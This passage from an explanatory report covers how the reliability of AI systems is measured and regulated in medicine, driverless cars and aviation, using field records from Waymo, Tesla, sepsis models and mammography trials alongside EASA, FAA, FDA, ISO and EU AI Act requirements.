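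The details still varied a great deal. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases there. The last row of the table covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores that early. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

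An alarm can also influence the data researchers use to judge it. In this study, a case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

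### Recalls of medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for failures across the whole American market by matching 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration with the agency's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Nearly all of the AI devices had been cleared by a route that does not require prospective testing on people. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for all devices cleared by that route.

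The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* later found a similar association. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study.

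These records do not prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Companies that skip such studies may also be less careful in other ways, and 27 of the 182 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards. Recalls also undercount failures, because somebody has to notice a problem first. A model that misses slightly more tumours at one hospital than at another may never prompt a recall.

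### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence for a medical AI system before wide use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by a program called Transpara. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also gave the radiologists decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

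Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups and that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin.

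Because the trial was randomised, both groups came from the same population and passed through the same clinics, so an unusual scanner or an older population cannot explain a difference between them. The trial also tested the program together with its users, who might ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Size matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the interim results, after 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

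The result applies to women in Sweden's public screening programme, one type of mammography machine and one AI system. It does not bound the error rate on another manufacturer's machines or in a population with a different cancer rate. Non-randomised studies cited in the European paper are encouraging, with detection increases of 17% and 18%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers AI use in Germany's programme.

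The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rules, the share of these cancers seen by only one radiologist would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. The update looks like an improvement, but no randomised trial has tested it. Regulators' rules for such updates substitute for repeating the trial each time.

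### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the longest public record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, using federally required reports for its own cars and police records for human drivers. It leaves freeways out of the human figures, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

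These are the rates of crashes with any reported injury, per million miles:

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
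| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures imply three instead of 58, a reduction of 95% with an interval of about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not give a separate death rate, and its mileage is slightly less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths.

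These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The choice of human benchmark adds more uncertainty. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The count of serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and some reports arrive late.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers removed duplicate reports, then judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars were ones a person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

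This supports Waymo's main result, but the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS counted crashes without injuries and used an earlier period, so its figures need not match Waymo's. The institute mainly criticizes the reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates have also called Waymo's data incomplete.

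The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing the average driver reduces crashes, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo acknowledges this difference and says the comparison is not meant to decide whether its cars are safe enough.

### School buses and closed lanes

In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, in some cases after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo recalled its software that December. These violations usually don't cause a crash, so they hardly affect crash rates, even though each one could endanger a child.

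On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police vehicle holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune.

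The California DMV's ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways covers both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the safety problems. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Safety problems had already stopped its freeway rides in California once that year.

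The good average did not reveal this, partly because its human benchmark covered only surface streets. But even an average that included freeways could have hidden the problem. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a construction closure, and the crash rate there were 100 times the rate elsewhere, the closures would raise the overall rate by only about 1%.

### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This software is a run-time monitor, with the driver as the fallback. The monitor relied on the same cameras as the driving software, so glare could affect both at once.

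In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to NHTSA, Tesla's responses include further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

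Tesla began work on an improved monitor the day after it sent NHTSA a report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026, the investigation was open and had not led to a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far the system can see in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to warn the driver. It also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many miles the system has driven in poor visibility. Monthly totals that combine all weather would not provide that figure.

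### New software and new cities

Field records measure how often a system fails in the conditions in which it has operated. They may also predict the near future if little changes. At the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had an injury-crash rate of 0.71 per million miles. At that rate, they would have had about 71 injury crashes over the roughly 100 million miles added to Waymo's published record by June 2026. The published figures imply about 61. The 2025 average therefore predicted the next half-year fairly well, even though it pooled several versions of the software.

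A single software update is harder to assess. By the formula for failure-free testing, cars running it would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate of such crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's whole fleet would need roughly four weeks to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. If the update were dangerous, the public would be exposed to it for much of that time.

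More frequent events give an earlier signal, but not an immediate one. In ten days, the fleet drives about 5 million miles and would normally have three or four injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet would have about seven, but it would also have seven or more about 5% of the time if the update changed nothing. Waymo pools data from its software versions because smaller samples have less statistical power, and it relies on a separate safety review to approve each release.

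Results from earlier cities may also fail to predict results in a new one. Atlanta's injury-crash rate of 0.81 fell within the range of rates Waymo had published earlier for four other cities. This is encouraging, but Waymo does not choose its cities at random, so the next one may differ more. None of the first four gets much snow, but Denver, where the company was preparing driverless service in July 2026, does. In London, another planned location, the cars will have to drive on the left.

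### Staged deployment

A fleet can build a record only by driving among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but nearby cyclists don't choose to share the road with it. Delaying deployment also carries risk, because human drivers injure people too. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been.

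Staged deployment exposes few people to the system at first. Waymo starts in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel, then runs driverless cars for employees, and later offers rides to the public. In Houston, it served more than 100,000 people from a waiting list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone.

A simple calculation shows how stages can limit harm. The formula for failure-free testing puts the failure rate after n clean miles at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the next stage is m miles long, then

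expected failures in the next stage ≤ 3m/n

Doubling the total mileage could therefore mean up to three expected failures. To keep the expected number at or below 0.3, the developer can add at most a tenth of the miles driven so far at each stage. The developer still accepts some risk at every stage, and the limit holds only if the conditions and the software stay the same.

Early stages may therefore miss conditions that matter later. A few months of giving rides to employees may include few school buses with their stop signs extended, or no freeway closures at night. Developers can seek out such scenes with a specialist on board, but only if they think of them first.

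Hospitals can often test a model at almost no risk by running it silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors, and comparing the scores with what happens to the patients. Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Silent testing can reveal a poor threshold or a local difference in labelling, though not how doctors will respond to alerts.

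Staging also depends on knowing which version each user has and being able to withdraw it. California could identify Waymo's freeway service and stop it, even though no crash had been reported. In Tesla's case, the agency could not compare crashes before and after the update because it did not know which cars had the new monitor.

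## What regulators ask for in aviation, medicine and road transport

A test score, a proof and a fleet's crash record each support a narrow claim about a model. Before approving a system, a regulator must decide whether such claims justify its use. In several industries, developers present these claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

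### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case starts with one broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads in daylight". The developer keeps dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Britain's offshore oil industry had to adopt the method after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Assessors therefore look for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail.

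In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. A system that brakes an aircraft on the ground when its camera detects an obstacle can illustrate the stages.

The first stage describes the system's surroundings, the network's role and the safety requirement the network must meet. Suppose the system may miss at most one obstacle in 10,000, the camera takes ten pictures of each obstacle, and one detection is enough to trigger the brakes. The second stage turns that limit into requirements for the network. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the obstacle in about 40% of pictures, because 0.4^10 is roughly one in 10,000. If a fogged lens makes the network miss all ten together, it can miss only one picture in 10,000. The allowed miss rate therefore depends on whether misses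 are independent in the conditions of use, and developers have to justify that assumption in the safety case.

In the third stage, the developer specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and shows that the collected data meet the specification. Here the specification might call for pictures of baggage carts from every side, at dusk and in rain. In the fourth stage, the developer justifies the choice of model and training method. In the fifth, the trained model is verified by testing or formal proof, using data withheld from the people who trained it. In the last stage, the developer tests the network inside the complete system and plans how to detect when an assumption no longer holds.

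AMLAS provides no new way to bound R_Q. Its fifth stage uses the kinds of evidence described in earlier sections, and that evidence covers a shift only if somebody has written the shift into the requirements. The advantage of AMLAS is that a reviewer can find and challenge each assumption. Anyone preparing an AMLAS case for the pneumonia model would have had to explain why X-rays from two hospital systems represented those of a third.

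### Aviation's assurance levels

In aviation, the evidence regulators require depends on how much harm a failure could do. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a network that identifies the device plugged into an aircraft's computer from its electrical behaviour. The system needs assurance level D when it is used for cabin lighting but level A when it is used for emergency lighting, although the task is the same.

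The table below lists the usual targets for large aircraft. The fourth column shows the result of the formula for failure-free testing at 95% confidence, and the last shows the code coverage required by DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Code that tests must exercise |
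|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | No requirement |

The rates apply to failures of a whole system. DO-178C prescribes how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software, but it sets no failure rate for the software because nobody could confirm the strictest rates by testing.

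Two of its checks do not work for neural networks. The first is traceability. Engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that nothing is missing or unnecessary. A rule such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet" corresponds to particular lines of code. But engineers cannot point to a requirement that explains why one of a network's million parameters is 0.031 instead of 0.029.

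The second check, structural coverage, records which parts of the code run during tests based on the requirements. Code that never runs may point to a missing test or to a function that nobody asked for. A network layer, however, performs the same calculation on every input:

output = ReLU(W · x + b)

Coverage does not examine the numbers W and b, which hold what the network has learned. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A network with random parameters would also pass. Slides by Cofer (2023) add that coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour or a lack of training data. In the earlier example of stars and moons, a network that used location would get the same coverage as one that used shape.

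### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to add "learning assurance", which is systematic work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs, generalises and withstands disturbances well enough. The current guidance, Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI (EASA, March 2024), covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight.

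According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained on labelled data before deployment, and no learned components at levels A or B. It does not accept any model that keeps learning in service.

Of the regulators discussed here, EASA comes closest to asking for a certificate, in Objective LM-04 of its concept paper. Under that objective, the developer "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which EASA describes as limits on the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation. But the theorems behind such bounds limit only R_P, as an earlier section explained. The step from R_P to R_Q depends on a separate objective, under which the developer must show that the data were sampled independently and from the right distribution.

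For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, the developer can use standard statistical tests to compare distributions. EASA acknowledges that this may not be enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests a function that estimates the probability that a data set is in-distribution, but such a function has the same weaknesses as the detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier. Rare conditions are hard to check by either method. If a type of haze occurs on one flight in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 flights has a 37% chance of missing it.

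EASA also concedes that bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, the developer can use a large independent test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the size of the network, so in practice a held-out test can supply the number for LM-04.

Other objectives address shift more directly, but they require test cases instead of a bound. The developer must check that the model remains stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout its operational design domain. The developer must also test the model in adverse conditions within that domain, such as snow and fog for a camera. The developer proposes which results are acceptable and must justify that choice.

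EASA's guidance is stricter about known changes. If a developer moves an approved function from one airport to another, the developer has to collect and label data for the new conditions, recalculate the generalisation bound and repeat the model's tests. If only the on-board computer changes, the work on the trained model still counts, but the developer must verify the implementation again.

### Issue 3 and the draft rules

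On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds rule-based AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the draft splits LM-04 into an a priori objective, S-LM-06, and an a posteriori one, SU-LM-14. The first concerns the bound a developer can derive in advance from learning theory, and the second concerns verifying how well the finished model generalises. They consider theoretical bounds still too loose for large networks to meet the first objective. Their Safety Nets meet the second by checking every grid point. No such check is possible for a large network that processes camera images, so the split clarifies the problem for these networks but does not solve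 it.

The concept papers are guidance. The binding rules are to come from a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act and which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

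### The American route and the Collins adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out an incremental approach, and an applicant with a new kind of system negotiates an "issue paper" that records how the applicant will show that the system complies. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page for draft aircraft certification policy listed nothing open for comment.

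In the best-known case, a Collins Aerospace function recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function for its low risk, and the FAA classed it as level D. The company submitted its test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain, the origin of the training data and the training procedure. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out an acceptable means of compliance for the function.

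Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see this as proof that existing processes can certify learned software. It is a precedent, but a favourable case, with two advantages that a network looking for obstacles on a runway lacks. A pilot can reject a poor recommendation, and a wrong one has a minor effect. A developer replacing an existing algorithm can also run the old one to get the expected answer for any number of test inputs.

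In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues develop a safety argument for a harder case, a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They use the Overarching Properties, three general conditions meant to allow new kinds of evidence. Luettig and colleagues list them as intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the system does what the specification says) and innocuity (anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm). Innocuity is hard to show for a network because the network may rely on a hidden shortcut, the kind of extra behaviour this condition is meant to exclude.

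Some companies worry that regulators will be too demanding. AIA, an American aerospace trade association, argues that AI should face no stricter safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. That is a reasonable safety target, but the same evidence may not be enough to show that AI meets it, because traceability and coverage provide almost no information about a neural network.

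### ED-324 and the dispute over process

Manufacturers want a single standard for learned models because airlines fly the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have been writing one together since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December and supporting documents due in 2027.

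The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, so the delay is not surprising. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, reports that count and gives a target date of June 2026.

The first edition of the standard will cover only models trained on labelled data and fixed before deployment, at level C or below. Engineers must first assess what a failure could do, and if the result is level A or B, they cannot use the standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for those two levels. The table above suggests that the obstacle is testing time, since 3,000 failure-free hours are easy to collect and 300,000 are conceivable for a fleet or a simulator, but 3 billion are not.

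The FAA's main objection, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, is that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over what the finished model does. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six properties and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
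- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The tumour-detection experiments support the FAA's position, because a record of a careful process would have looked equally good for the networks that did well at the new hospital and those that did badly.

Measuring the finished model is not enough either. Expected error depends on both the model and the data distribution, and only the history of the data shows which distribution the test represents. That history can also reveal mistakes such as the overlap between training and test patients in the eye-screening case. Test results and data history therefore provide different information, and the committee includes requirements for both performance and process.

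The committee's presentation is harder to defend when it describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model with a 1% error rate fits neither description until someone decides which errors are acceptable and estimates how often the conditions that cause them will arise.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that reads images, the evidence is often a test on stored patient data. The FDA seldom requires a prospective clinical trial, and no general rule sets a minimum number of hospitals for the test or a limit on the error at other hospitals.

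The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, along with subgroup results and confidence intervals. Guidance does not bind companies, and a confidence interval from one group of hospitals covers only chance variation within that group, as Epic's first sepsis model showed.

Under a 2016 law, software that gives doctors recommendations is not a medical device, and needs no clearance, if doctors can review the reasons for the recommendations themselves and the software meets certain other conditions. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

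A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission, which discourages companies from retraining a model when conditions shift. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company could plan to retrain an X-ray model for a new brand of scanner and release it only if it still detects at least 90% of cases on a separate test set. If the FDA has authorised the plan and the company follows it, the update needs no new submission.

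Such a plan is useful for shifts that somebody has predicted. It also creates a statistical risk if the company keeps trying. Suppose an update that does not meet the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such updates independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or tighten the threshold, and it should specify when to collect new test data.

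After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as certain malfunctions. They have no general duty to measure accuracy at each hospital, although the FDA can require monitoring for particular devices. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how companies and hospitals could measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect changes in it.

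### Standards and approval for road vehicles

Carmakers have several overlapping standards. An older one, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when a working camera fails to recognise a child in a costume.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can analyse and test the known hazards. For the unknown ones, they have to search, by driving and simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Good–Turing formula, from statistics, gives a rough idea of how much is left to find:

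chance that the next scene is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (scenes recorded)

If a fleet has recorded 100,000 independent scenes and 50 kinds of scene appeared only once, about one new scene in 2,000 will be of a kind the fleet has not recorded. This estimate also holds only for P, the distribution the recorded scenes came from, so it fails if the fleet moves to a city with different scenes.

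ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI components. Like AMLAS, it runs from safety requirements through data and testing to an assurance argument and monitoring during use. It is a "publicly available specification", which has less formal standing than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600 covers the driverless vehicle as a whole. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. It also requires indicators that can show when the safety case is wrong. For example, if the case depends on the car overlooking a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 encounters, the company has to keep checking that rate on the road.

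US law does not generally require a car to meet any of these standards before it is sold. Manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The federal government does not approve driving software before sale, but it collects crash reports and can order a recall. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

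The EU requires approval before fully automated vehicles are deployed. Under a 2022 regulation, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, review its safety argument and test the vehicle. Manufacturers must also report on safety in service. The regulation mentions an indicative target of one death in 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. Showing that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. That is nearly three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026, so a new manufacturer has to rely on simulation and on arguments about how well the simulation represents real roads.

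Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The UN regulation adopted in 2026 uses a similar standard. A comparison with a good driver is easier for the public to understand than a death rate, but authorities must still decide which situations to compare and how often each one occurs.

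### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers many industries. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the places, people and circumstances in which the system will operate. Developers must look for biases and gaps in the data.

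Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, for example through backup systems. The article does not set a minimum accuracy or robustness, specify which distribution shifts a system must withstand, or require a proof of robustness.

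These articles apply directly to many AI medical devices, but not to aircraft or cars. For those, the Act amends existing aviation and vehicle laws so that future rules take its requirements into account. EASA (2026) describes NPA 2025-07 as part of that process.

Under the original timetable, the requirements were due to apply to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026, and to regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

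A major reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a developer who follows it is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management, and separate drafts cover data and robustness. Until those standards are finished, "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" have no agreed technical meaning.

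### Limits on use in place of a bound

Without a bound on R_Q, regulators exclude the most dangerous functions, restrict the conditions of use or require a person to make the decision. These limits can reduce harm even if nobody knows how fast a model's error grows under shift.

They still depend on a good description of the permitted conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, write that such descriptions are often incomplete, and that the ways in which conditions affect one another can be almost impossible to define beforehand. They propose building the description from recorded data. Each recorded condition i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are, and the scores combine as

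α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A condition counts as inside the domain if α(x) is above a threshold. A monitor can use this test to detect that the aircraft has left familiar conditions, provided the recorded quantities include whatever has changed. The test does not show that the model is accurate in familiar conditions.

The table compares the main approval systems at the end of 2026.

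| Sector | Evidence asked for | Numerical bound under shift | Limits that stand in for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Learning assurance, including a generalisation bound | Not required; the bound assumes representative data | No learned components at levels A or B; no learning in service |
| Aviation, US | Evidence agreed for each product | No general requirement | Low-risk functions first; fixed models |
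| Medical devices, US | Usually equivalence to an existing device, with tests on patient data | Not required | Stated use and patients; changes only as authorised |
| Road vehicles, US | The maker's own certification, crash reports and some state permits | Not required | Permitted areas and conditions; recalls |
| Road vehicles, EU | Audit, safety argument, tests and reports from service | Not required; an indicative death rate | Approved operational design domain |
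| Road vehicles, UK | Safety at least equal to a careful and competent driver | Not required | Authorised places and circumstances |
| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Representative data, stated accuracy and robustness | Not required | Intended purpose and human oversight |
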